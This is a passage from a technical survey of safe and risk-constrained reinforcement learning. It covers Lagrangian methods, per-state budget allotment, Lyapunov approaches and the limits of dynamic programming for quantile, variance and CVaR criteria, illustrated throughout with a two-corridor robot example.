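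Tomilin and colleagues formally require the expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state. Their test averages the cost over episodes, so it checks only an ordinary expected budget. In the corridors, with a limit of 0.5, a policy that takes the short cut only in Z would pass the test but violate the formal requirement in Z.

Other experiments give mixed results on how well PPO-Lagrangian meets its cost limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), its average cost was between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20, although its reward was close to zero on two of them. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that its cost stayed above the limit for long periods, but that paper proposes a rival method.

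An average also hides the worst episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) measured trained PPO-Lagrangian policies over 1,200 episodes of a simulated driving task. The cost exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes, and in most of those (13.2% of all episodes) it was more than four times the limit.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Many proofs for primal-dual methods apply only to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it for the whole run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing all of those policies, and that any one of them may violate the limit badly. A designer would rather deploy the last policy, but it may perform poorly if the multiplier oscillates.

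Their method adds a bonus for randomness, equal to $\tau$ times the *entropy* of the policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus removes the ties, so that every price has a single best policy. In corridor Z, the robot then takes the short cut with probability

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 3)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a multiplier of 3 gives $z = 0.5$ and a multiplier of 3.14 gives $z \approx 0.2$, so a suitable multiplier can now select the mixture. The bonus also distorts the policy. For a budget of 0.5 and $\tau = 1$, the robot takes the short cut 73% of the time in Z and 27% of the time in Y, and earns 1.23 instead of 1.5. The loss is negligible with $\tau = 0.1$.

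Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within an error $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the limits after roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates, if the algorithm solves the MDP accurately for each setting of the multipliers. With a single update per setting and a good initial policy, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates instead of 4. Unlike most earlier results, these don't require every state to be a possible starting state. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and a simple class of approximate policies, but not deep networks.

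### Guarantees during learning

A guarantee for the last policy still allows violations during learning, and the usual way of counting them can hide these violations by letting episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it. If the expected cost alternates between 35 and 15 over 100 episodes with a limit of 25, the violations add up to zero. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the excesses, which gives 500. They argue that in applications such as automated anaesthesia, a safe episode doesn't make up for a harmful one.

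Their algorithm tightens the budget by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. The margin reduces the best achievable reward. In the corridors, this reduction is 3 per unit of budget, so lowering an expected budget from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the best reward by $3 \cdot 0.05 = 0.15$. The algorithm also adds an entropy bonus and a term that holds down the multiplier, to prevent oscillations from using up the margin.

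Zuo and colleagues prove that the total excess over $T$ episodes grows at most logarithmically and that the last policy converges. Earlier methods whose last policy converges allowed the excess to grow almost in proportion to $T$. But the new method learns slowly. Its total shortfall in reward grows roughly as $T^{5/6}$, so reducing the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of ten takes a million times as many episodes.

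*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) removes the excess completely, as long as the algorithm's statistical estimates hold. In the first episode, the algorithm mixes a policy known to have a low cost with one assumed to have the highest possible cost. In the corridors with a budget of 0.25, if it is known only that going slowly costs 0 and that nothing costs more than 1, the robot could follow an untested policy with probability 0.25 and go slowly otherwise. This keeps the episode's expected cost within the budget, but its actual cost may still be 1.

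## Dividing an expected budget among the next states

A Lagrange multiplier coordinates choices across states by applying the same penalty per unit of cost in every state. A planner can also coordinate them by giving each state its own budget. With each action, the agent decides how much expected cost to allow in each possible next state.

Suppose the agent is in state $s$, and its expected cost from there to the end of the run may be at most $b$. It picks an action $a$ and an *allotted budget* $b(s')$ for every possible next state, such that

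$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le b.$$

If the agent then keeps its expected cost from each next state within that state's budget, its expected cost from $s$ is at most $b$, by the evaluation equation. The rule excludes no deterministic policy that respects the budget, because the agent can allot to each next state exactly what the policy costs from there. The Bellman equation is therefore

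$$V_h(s,b) = \max_{a,\; b(\cdot)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}\big(s',\, b(s')\big) \Big],$$

where the maximum is over the choices that satisfy the inequality. After the last step, the value is 0 if $b \ge 0$ and $-\infty$ otherwise. Discounting the cost only puts a factor $\gamma$ in front of the sum in the inequality.

In the corridor example, the robot starts with $b = 0.5$ and moves by chance to Y or Z. Without randomisation, the short cut needs a budget of 1 in either corridor, so the planner only has to compare allotments of 0 and 1.

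| Budget for Y | Budget for Z | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | over budget |

The best choice is to allot 0 to Y and 1 to Z. Chong and colleagues' formula gives the same residual limits, but the planner now finds them by working backwards instead of checking a finished plan. The remaining budget would be 0.5 in both corridors, because the robot has spent nothing when it arrives.

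This makes the constraint enforceable in each state again, because the permitted choices depend only on $s$ and $b$. The plan is also time-consistent, since taking the short cut is optimal in Z with a budget of 1 and going slowly is optimal in Y with a budget of 0. But Haviv's objection to expected limits still applies, because a planner will still give a rare state a very large budget if that maximises reward.

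### Early dynamic programs for expected budgets

In *Constrained Markovian decision processes* (2000), Piunovskiy and Mao used dynamic programming to construct optimal policies under limits on expected totals. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) explains that the state in that method combines the probability distribution over the original states with the expected budget still available. A decision sets the action probabilities in all states at once. For the corridors, the planner would choose $y$ and $z$ together, so a single step of the equation contains the whole problem.

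*Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (Chen and Blankenship, 2004) introduced separate budgets for the next states. As Piunovskiy describes it, the agent chooses an action together with a new threshold for each possible next state. He considers the two approaches almost equivalent in computation, with Chen and Blankenship's perhaps taking slightly less.

Piunovskiy's own example is a queue with one server. The system turns away any customer who arrives while the server is busy, at a penalty of 1. The server can work faster for an extra cost of 1 per step, and a budget limits the expected discounted total of this cost. Suppose a customer arrives with probability 0.5 in each step, the server finishes with probability 0.4 at normal speed and 0.8 at high speed, and $\gamma = 0.9$. His formula implies that each unit of budget reduces the expected discounted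 penalty by about 0.20, regardless of when the server works faster. Many policies are therefore optimal, as long as they use the whole budget.

If the budget instead limits undiscounted spending on every run, he finds that the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever the server is busy and the remaining budget allows it. Fast work then uses the same amount of budget early or late, but avoiding an early penalty is worth more than avoiding a later one.

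These equations are hard to use on larger problems. In *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, Chang (2023) points out that Chen and Blankenship's equation requires maximising over whole threshold functions, and sees a similar difficulty in Piunovskiy and Mao's equation.

### The knapsack problem inside each update

Allotting budgets to the next states is a knapsack problem in which each state is an item. In the corridors, the short cuts in Y and Z both have a weight of ½, their values are ½ and 1½ respectively, and the knapsack has a capacity of ½. With 50 next states and two possible budgets for each, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. McMahan notes that even with only two budgets per state, a single Bellman update is NP-hard.

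Dividing the budget is much easier if the agent may randomise. As in the linear program for the corridors, the planner can allocate the budget first where it yields the most reward per unit and stop partway through an option, which isn't possible in a knapsack with indivisible items. Linear programming is therefore usually the simpler method for expected budgets and randomised policies.

McMahan wants deterministic policies because random behaviour can be undesirable in itself, as with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Feinberg proved in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy under an expected budget is NP-hard. For nearly 25 years, no one knew whether an efficient algorithm could approximate the best policy in general.

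McMahan's algorithms use a standard method for knapsack problems. For each action, the planner goes through the next states one at a time and records only the running total of the probability-weighted budgets it has allotted. If two partial divisions have the same total, the planner keeps only the better one. Rounding makes equal totals common. With 50 next states, two budgets for each and 1,000 possible totals, the planner makes about 100,000 comparisons instead of $10^{15}$.

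This method only works if the planner can combine the costs of the next states one at a time. The time-recursive condition doesn't guarantee that, since it lets a function $f$ combine them all at once. McMahan therefore calls a criterion *time-space-recursive* if a second recursion, over the next states, computes $f$:

$$g(t) = \alpha\Big(\beta\big(P(t \mid s,a),\, C_{h+1}(t)\big),\; g(t+1)\Big), \qquad g(S+1) = 0.$$

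Here $t$ ranges over the states from 1 to $S$, and $g(1)$ is the value of $f$. The function $\alpha$ must be non-decreasing, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be computable in constant time. For an expected cost, $\beta$ multiplies the cost by its probability and $\alpha$ adds the results. For a worst-case total, $\beta$ removes impossible states and $\alpha$ takes the maximum. A median does not fit this pattern so easily, because the median of three costs can't be computed from one of them and the median of the other two.

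### Demanding reward instead of allotting cost

Rounding budgets can make a policy overspend. To avoid this, McMahan's algorithm of 2024 reverses the problem and looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a required reward. The state now contains a *value demand* $v$, and the agent chooses an action and a demand for each next state such that

$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ge v.$$

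The planner computes the lowest expected cost for every demand and then picks the largest demand whose cost is within the budget. In the corridors, this cost is 0 for a demand of 0, 0.5 for demands up to 1.5, and 1 for demands up to 2. With a budget of 0.5, the planner picks 1.5 and passes a demand of 0 to Y and a demand of 3 to Z.

The algorithm rounds the demands down. This makes them easier to meet, so the cost stays within the budget and only the reward can fall short. The rounding errors accumulate over the steps of the run and over the next states within each update. To keep the total loss below $\varepsilon$, the demands must be multiples of

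$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. With 10 steps, 10 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 0.0009.

McMahan proves that for one time-space-recursive constraint, the algorithm either reports correctly that no policy is feasible or finds a deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. It takes on the order of $H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^3$ operations, where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. The theorem covers expected, almost-sure and anytime constraints, and answers Feinberg's long-standing question. But with 10 steps, 10 states, two actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is about $2 \cdot 10^{15}$ operations, so it doesn't guarantee a practical planner. (There are about $10^{30}$ deterministic Markov policies for a problem of this size.)

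### Several budgets, with a small overrun

The 2024 algorithm can't handle two constraints at once. With two constraints, finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard for expected budgets, as it is for anytime budgets, so an efficient algorithm probably has to allow policies that exceed a budget by some amount.

In a 2025 algorithm, McMahan accepts this and goes back to allotting budgets. The state contains one budget for each constraint, and each constraint has its own rule for combining the next states. In McMahan's vehicle example, the CO2 budgets combine as a weighted sum, while every possible next state must individually satisfy the fuel limit.

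| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the state | a demanded reward | a budget for each constraint |
| Constraints | one | a fixed number, possibly of different types |
| Reward | within $\varepsilon$ of the best | at least the best |
| Cost | within the budget | at most $\varepsilon$ over each budget |

"The best" here means the best reward among policies that respect the exact budgets. Suppose the corridor robot has an expected budget of 0.45 and may not randomise. The short cut in Z has an expected cost of 0.5, so the robot cannot take any short cut, and its best reward is 0. The 2024 algorithm keeps to this budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the 2025 guarantee also permits the short cut in Z, which would earn 1.5.

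Because the 2025 algorithm rounds costs instead of rewards, it needs a further condition on how costs combine. McMahan calls a criterion *shortly recursive* if

$$C_h = c_h(s,a) + \mathop{f}_{s'}\; g\big(P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, C_{h+1}(s').$$

The function $f$ is non-decreasing and combines two numbers at a time. It is also associative, so the planner can group the next states in any way. The function $g$ turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The combination must also be a *short map*, which means that if no input changes by more than some amount, the output doesn't change by more than that amount either. Without this condition, a rule that doubled the next costs would double their rounding errors at each step, and after 20 steps the earliest error would be about a million times larger. Averages and maxima are short maps, so errors from different steps add up but don't get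 multiplied. The 2024 algorithm didn't need the condition because it rounded rewards, which always combine as an average.

The 2025 algorithm rounds up to multiples of $\varepsilon/(1 + (S+1)H)$. For $m$ constraints, its running time grows as

$$\frac{H^{6m+1}\, S^{4m+2}\, A\, (c_{\max}-c_{\min})^{3m}}{\varepsilon^{3m}}.$$

With 10 steps, 10 states, costs between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each additional constraint multiplies the bound by $10^{13}$. McMahan proves that some such growth is unavoidable. If the number of constraints can grow with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds its budgets by at most $\varepsilon$ is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon$.

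### Uncertain transition probabilities

In a *robust* constrained MDP, the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given range, and a policy must satisfy the constraint in the worst case. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that the agent may then need memory even when the constraint applies only to an expectation. The paper's constraint sets a minimum for a useful quantity, called utility, instead of a maximum for a cost.

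In their example, the process passes through state A or state B and then reaches state C. State A gives 1 unit of reward and state B gives 1 unit of utility. In C, the agent chooses between another unit of reward and another unit of utility, and its expected utility must be at least 1. An agent that remembers which state it passed through can choose whichever it lacks and so get 1 unit of each on every run.

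Without memory, the agent must choose utility in C with a fixed probability $q$. Suppose the probability of A lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for utility is 0.6, so $q$ must be at least 0.6. The worst case for reward is 0.4, which gives an expected reward of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. If the probability of A were exactly 0.5, $q = 0.5$ would be enough, and the agent's expected reward would be 1 without memory.

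Ganguly and Ghosh provide the memory by making the remaining required utility part of the state. Their algorithm requires the worst-case expected utility from each such state onward to be at least that amount. They prove that, for one common way of measuring the uncertainty, about $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit. In one of two test environments, the algorithm reached the same reward as existing methods in fewer iterations. In the other, it mostly met the limit, while the existing methods did not.

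The bound on lost reward assumes that the optimal policy meets the demand in every augmented state, but it doesn't in the corridors. The remaining budget is 0.5 in both corridors, so the algorithm would take each short cut half the time. If the probability of each corridor may differ from ½ by up to 0.01, this policy earns 0.99 in the worst case. A policy that takes the short cut only in Z, with probability 0.98, also meets the limit and earns 1.44 in the worst case.

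Allotted budgets avoid this loss. The agent only has to satisfy the allotment inequality for the worst probabilities:

$$c(s,a) + \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s') \le b.$$

In the corridors, this permits a budget of 0 for Y and 0.98 for Z. In Ganguly and Ghosh's example, the allotments also give the agent the memory it needs. The agent can require 1 unit of utility from both A and B, and then it still has to collect that unit in C if it came through A, but not if it came through B.

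### Fixing the division in advance

A planner can avoid the knapsack problem by fixing every state's budget before it maximises reward. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a *Lyapunov function*, a tool that control engineers use to derive a global property of a system from local conditions. Here it is a non-negative number $L(s)$ for each state, with $L(s_0) \le B$ at the start. If costs may depend on the action, the local condition on the policy is

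$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s') \Big] \le L(s).$$

This is the allotment inequality with $L(s')$ as the budget of each next state. To see that it implies the global limit, apply it at the start and then again in each state that follows. After $n$ steps, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(s_n)\big] \le L(s_0) \le B.$$

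Since $L$ is never negative, the expected cost can't exceed $B$, however long the run. The permitted action probabilities in each state depend only on $L$, so ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy that satisfies the condition. But if $L$ divides the budget badly, that policy may get much less reward than the best policy under the original limit.

The planner needs a baseline policy that already respects the budget. The simplest choice for $L(s)$ is the baseline's expected cost from $s$. Chang uses this rule for deterministic policies and shows that the resulting policy's expected cost is no higher than the baseline's from any state. Its reward may be lower than the best possible. For example, if the baseline in the corridors always goes slowly, $L$ is 0 everywhere and the robot can never take a short cut, even though its budget is 0.5.

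Chang also considers a version that lets the agent use up the whole gap, at each state, between the permitted cost and the current policy's cost. This can push the cost over the limit. Suppose that state $x$ has a limit of 0 and leads, at no cost, to a state $y$ with a limit of 10, where the agent then stays. The current policy incurs no cost in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rule lets the agent incur a cost of 1 per step in $y$, for a discounted total of 10. The rule still permits the move from $x$ to $y$, so the cost from $x$ rises to 9, which exceeds its limit of 0.

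Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by including later allowances in the budgets of earlier states. They add an extra cost to some or all steps of the baseline, and let $L(s)$ be the baseline's expected total of ordinary and extra costs from $s$. The extra costs must not raise $L(s_0)$ above $B$. One option is to add the same extra cost at every step, equal to the unused budget divided by the expected number of steps. Another is to choose the extra costs with a linear program that maximizes their sum over all states. Its solution puts the whole extra cost in the state that the baseline visits least.

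With the slow baseline, these options give the following results in the corridors, if the starting state counts as a step.

| Extra cost | $L(\text{Y})$ | $L(\text{Z})$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every step, first round | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Same at every step, after many rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All in Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All in Z | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In each round, the planner uses the latest policy as the new baseline. The linear program doesn't include reward, and it could choose either Y or Z because the robot visits both equally often. If Y were slightly rarer, the program would choose Y. The new policy would then use the whole budget there, leaving nothing for Z in later rounds.

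Chow and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of extra cost, the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it. This condition is very strict. In their test problem, with up to 200 steps and a budget of 5, the baseline's action probabilities could differ from the optimal ones by at most about 0.00006 in any state, even if the baseline had no cost. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify and that their practical algorithms have no guarantee of optimality. The safety guarantee is much stronger. If the first policy respects the budget, every later one does too, and in the version based on policy iteration, performance never gets worse.

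The test problem was a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. The agent had to reach a goal quickly while crossing at most five obstacles on average, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the limit, but it performed worse as obstacles became denser. The multiplier method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit at high densities. Methods that replaced the budget with more conservative limits improved little on the baseline.

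Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks on this grid, with budgets of 1 and 5. Once their algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe. The multiplier method violated the limit more frequently and often earned less reward. These 2018 results come from small simulated problems. Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 comparison covers eight algorithms, including several multiplier methods but none based on Lyapunov functions.

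McMahan suggests learning the division instead. A function with adjustable parameters would set the budget of each next state, and the algorithm would alternate between solving the resulting MDP and improving the parameters. The learned division could take reward into account, unlike the linear program for the extra costs. In a test on knapsack problems, a version of this approach was faster than both the 2025 algorithm and a textbook method, but it did worst at staying within the budget.

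### Counting what the policy has usually spent

*Backward value functions* provide another local limit. Let $K^\pi_h(s)$ be the average amount that policy $\pi$ has spent before step $h$ on the runs that are in state $s$ at that step. The recursion for this average works forwards:

$$K^\pi_{h+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h = s,\, a_h = a \mid s_{h+1} = s')\, \big[ K^\pi_h(s) + c(s,a) \big], \qquad K^\pi_1 = 0.$$

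The local condition adds the expected cost $C^\pi_h(s)$ still to come:

$$K^\pi_h(s) + C^\pi_h(s) \le B \quad \text{in every state and at every step}.$$

At any step, the average of the left-hand side over all states, weighted by their probabilities, is the policy's expected total cost. If the condition holds in every state, the expected total stays within the budget. The converse is false, because the average can be within the budget even when some states are above it. In the corridors, the robot has incurred no cost when it has to choose, so the condition limits its expected cost to 0.5 in each. Its best policy under this condition is to take each short cut half the time, for a reward of 1.

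The loss depends on how the designer describes the states. The delivery robot, for example, has an expected budget of 2. It first crosses a yard at a cost of 0 or 2, and may then climb a ramp for another 2. If the state doesn't record whether the yard is muddy, the expected cost of crossing is 1, so the robot can climb the ramp half the time and earn 7, the best reward for this budget. If the state does record it, crossing a muddy yard uses the whole budget. The junction after the yard is the same state in both cases, so the robot can never climb the ramp from there, even after a dry yard, and the reward falls to 4.

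The agent doesn't have to track the cost it has accumulated, because $K^\pi$ is an average that depends only on the state and the step. But this average changes with the policy, so a learning algorithm that checks a new policy against the old policy's averages may underestimate the cost if the new policy reaches the same states by higher-cost routes. The check is more reliable when each update changes the policy only slightly.

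## Limits on probabilities and on the worst outcomes

A budget on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single run, but a limit on every run may prevent the agent from doing anything useful. A designer can instead limit the probability that a run exceeds its budget (a chance constraint), or limit the variance or the CVaR of its total cost. Limiting a *quantile* of the total cost is equivalent to a chance constraint. For example, the 0.9-quantile is the lowest cost that at least 90% of runs stay at or below, so it is within the budget exactly when at most 10% of runs exceed the budget.

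All of these depend on the whole distribution of the total cost, not only on its average. Minimising them is easier when there is no reward to consider, so that case comes first.

### Working backwards with whole distributions

*Distributional reinforcement learning* tracks the probability of every possible total cost, not just the average. A planner could use these probabilities to try to minimise a quantile of the total cost by working backwards. In each state, it would compute the distribution of the total cost for every action, choose the action with the lowest quantile, and pass that distribution back to earlier states.

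Marthe and colleagues asked for which criteria this procedure always finds the best policy. Their theorem covers runs with a last step, no discounting and no added memory. Among continuous criteria, it leaves only the mean and the *exponential utilities*, apart from criteria that rank all distributions in the same order as one of these. For a total cost $Z$, the exponential utility is

$$U_\lambda(Z) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

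A positive $\lambda$ gives high costs extra weight, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the mean. For example, a fair coin toss between costs of 0 and 3 has a mean of 1.5, but with $\lambda = 1$ its exponential utility is about 2.36. A planner with this criterion would therefore choose a guaranteed cost of 2 over the coin toss.

The recursion works because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, so the immediate cost becomes a factor that the planner can take outside the average:

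$$e^{\lambda V_h(s)} = \min_a \Big[ e^{\lambda c(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{\lambda V_{h+1}(s')} \Big].$$

This equation needs only one number per state. Ordinary dynamic programming can therefore exactly optimise every continuous criterion that a planner can exactly optimise by tracking whole distributions.

### Independence and translation

The theorem rests on two properties that a criterion must have if the backward procedure is to work. *Independence* concerns the other branches. Suppose the criterion $s$ ranks the cost distribution $\mu$ at least as good as $\nu$. If chance decides whether the agent gets to make this choice or faces some other distribution $\rho$, the ranking must not reverse:

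$$s(\mu) \le s(\nu) \;\Longrightarrow\; s\big(p\mu + (1-p)\rho\big) \le s\big(p\nu + (1-p)\rho\big).$$

Under *translation*, adding the same constant, such as the amount the run has already spent, to every outcome of $\mu$ and $\nu$ must not reverse their ranking either. A planner that works backwards chooses between $\mu$ and $\nu$ before it considers that amount or the other branches, so a reversal would make its choice wrong.

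A quantile lacks independence. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a state where the total cost is 0, or to a state where the agent chooses between a certain cost of 1 and a 15% chance of a cost of 5. In the second state, the 0.9-quantile is 1 for the certain cost and 5 for the gamble, so a planner working backwards picks the certain cost. Half of all runs then cost 1, which makes the 0.9-quantile from the start 1. With the gamble it would be 0, because only 7.5% of runs would cost 5.

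The CVaR over the worst tenth of runs has the same problem. If the gamble is instead a 5% chance of a cost of 3, its CVaR is 1.5 from the state where the agent chooses but 0.75 from the start. The certain cost has a CVaR of 1 from either point.

The average of the squared total satisfies independence but not translation. A certain cost of 2 has a square of 4, while a fair coin toss between costs of 0 and 3 has an average square of 4.5, so the certain cost is better. If the run has already accumulated a cost of 5, the certain cost gives a squared total of 49 and the coin toss gives an average of $(25 + 64)/2 = 44.5$, so the coin toss is better.

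| Criterion | Independence | Translation | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | yes |
| Average squared total | yes | no | yes |
| Variance | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| Quantile | no | yes | no |
| Worst total | yes, with ties | yes | no |

(Continuity here assumes that all totals lie within a fixed range. It means that moving a little probability, or moving any probability a short distance, changes the criterion only a little.)

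The proof that only the mean and the exponential utilities remain takes four steps:

1. By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous criterion with independence ranks distributions by the average of some function $f$ of the total.
2. For each number $h$, let $\varphi(h)$ be the certain total that ranks equal to a fair coin toss between 0 and $h$.
3. By translation, the two must still rank equal after any amount $x$ is added to both, so $\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f(x + \varphi(h))$.
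4. Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\, f'(x)$. The ratio of $f''$ to $f'$ is therefore the same everywhere, and only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

### Worst-case cost lies outside the theorem

Backward induction can minimise the worst total cost of any possible run. McMahan's time-recursive condition covers this measure, although it isn't on the theorem's list. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the worst total isn't continuous. For example, if the total cost is otherwise always 0, adding a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 100 raises the average by only 0.0001 but raises the worst total to 100.

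The worst total satisfies independence only in the weak sense that adding the same branch to two choices never reverses their ranking. A guaranteed cost of 1 is better than a guaranteed cost of 5, but if another branch can cost 10 in either case, both choices have a worst total of 10, and the planner can pick either. The independence lemma as Marthe and colleagues print it also requires a strict preference to stay strict. Their proof only rules out reversals, and the printed version would exclude even the mean, because it covers mixtures that give zero weight to the two distributions being compared.

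Exponential utilities converge to the worst total as $\lambda$ grows. For the coin toss between 0 and 3, the value rises from 2.36 at $\lambda = 1$ to 2.93 at $\lambda = 10$. The worst total still satisfies the recursion, but unlike the exponential utilities, it is not continuous.

The theorem also doesn't apply to criteria that depend on more than the final total, such as the highest running total, or to methods that add a variable to the state. It therefore shows only that dynamic programming requires more than the original state to handle a quantile or a CVaR.

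### Why discounting makes exponential utility harder

With discounting, the planner multiplies later totals by $\gamma$ before adding the immediate cost. The ranking must then survive a change of scale as well as a shift, and an exponential utility fails this test. The reason is visible in the identity

$$U_\lambda(\gamma Z) = \gamma\, U_{\lambda\gamma}(Z).$$

A planner that uses $\lambda$ now must use the smaller value $\lambda\gamma$ at the next step, $\lambda\gamma^2$ at the one after, and so on. Discounting makes later costs matter less, which also reduces the risk they carry, so the agent should become less risk-averse over time. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the certain cost of 2 is better than the coin toss between 0 and 3 for the first seven steps, but the coin toss is better from the eighth step onwards.

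The planner can still find the best policy if it changes $\lambda$ at every step. Marthe and colleagues credit this method to Chung and Sobel, though they print a negative power of $\gamma$ where the identity requires a positive one. The resulting policy depends on the step even when the horizon is infinite, whereas a stationary policy is enough to optimize a discounted average. Without this adjustment, the mean is the only continuous criterion the planner can optimize.

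A planner could also keep $\lambda$ fixed and repeat the update

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma\, U_\lambda\big(V(s')\big) \Big],$$

where $U_\lambda$ applies to the random next state $s'$. This update is a contraction, so it converges to a unique solution, but the solution isn't the exponential utility of the discounted total. Discounting helps the iteration converge and at the same time breaks the link between the recursion and the quantity that the designer wanted to minimise.

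Even without discounting, a planner that can minimise an exponential utility can't necessarily enforce a limit on it in each state. In the two corridors, where the robot takes the short cut with probability $y$ in Y and $z$ in Z,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda C}\big] = 1 + \tfrac12 (y+z)\,(e^\lambda - 1).$$

A limit on this again restricts only the sum $y + z$. The same is true of any criterion that depends only on the distribution of the total cost, because $y + z$ determines that distribution in this example.

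### Computing a variance and limiting one

A planner can compute the variance of a fixed policy from the expected remaining cost $C_h(s)$ and the expected square of that cost, $M_h(s)$. Expanding the square of the immediate cost plus the later total gives

$$M_h(s) = c(s,a)^2 + 2\,c(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{h+1}(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_{h+1}(s').$$

The variance is $M_h(s) - C_h(s)^2$. If the immediate cost is 2 and the later total is 1 or 3 with equal probability, then $M = 4 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 + 5 = 17$, the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. The planner can compute averages of higher powers in the same way, as long as it also computes those of all the lower powers. These recursions also work with discounting.

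No fixed list of numbers per state is known to do the same for a quantile or a CVaR. Distributional methods instead approximate the distribution, for example with $N$ equally likely values in each state. Marthe and colleagues prove that the resulting error in a CVaR is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps divided by $N$. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a payoff of 0 or 1, using $N = 1{,}000$. For the average over the worst tenth of runs, their upper bound on the error is 24.5, while totals range from 0 to 70. The measured error followed the predicted trend but was several times smaller than the bound.

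Choosing a policy under a limit on variance is much harder. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove that maximising average total reward while keeping the variance of that total within a limit is NP-hard, even if the policy can be randomised and depend on the full history.

In their proof, the run ends immediately with probability 1/2, for a total reward of 0. Otherwise the agent goes through a list of whole numbers and must add each one to its total reward or subtract it. The variance is zero only if the total is 0 on every run, so to get zero variance the agent has to split the list into two groups with equal sums. This is the same problem that makes two anytime budgets hard.

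An agent may also need to remember past rewards to do as well as possible under a limit on variance. In another example from the paper, the agent can stop immediately with a reward of 0, or collect a random reward of 0 or 1 and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. The variance of the total reward must be zero. An agent that remembers the random reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, for a total of 1 on every run, but an agent without that memory has to stop immediately.

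This policy is the best under the limit, but it makes a lucky agent refuse a free reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent may even seek losses after an unexpectedly good start, because a total far above the mean increases the variance as much as one equally far below it. A designer who only wants to prevent bad outcomes may therefore prefer a criterion that ignores good ones, such as CVaR.

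Adding the running total to the state also makes planning easier. The variance is the average of the squared total minus the square of the average total, and once the state contains the running total, both averages are weighted sums of visit counts. For each target average, the planner can then use the linear program for expected budgets. The computation grows with the number of possible totals, which is manageable if the rewards are small whole numbers.

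If the policy depends only on the state and the time, the problem remains NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. In the proof, runs with totals of 1 and −1 reach the same state. An agent that knew its total could choose the reward that cancels it. Without the total, it has to make one choice that works for all the runs reaching that state, and the planner has to coordinate these choices across many states.

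### A CVaR recursion that fails at any resolution

A popular method for the CVaR adds a *risk level* to the state. This level is the fraction of runs, counted from the worst, that the planner averages over. It changes from state to state because bad runs are more common in some states than in others. Several papers claimed that this method finds the best policy if the planner divides the range of levels finely enough. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a problem that has only one decision.

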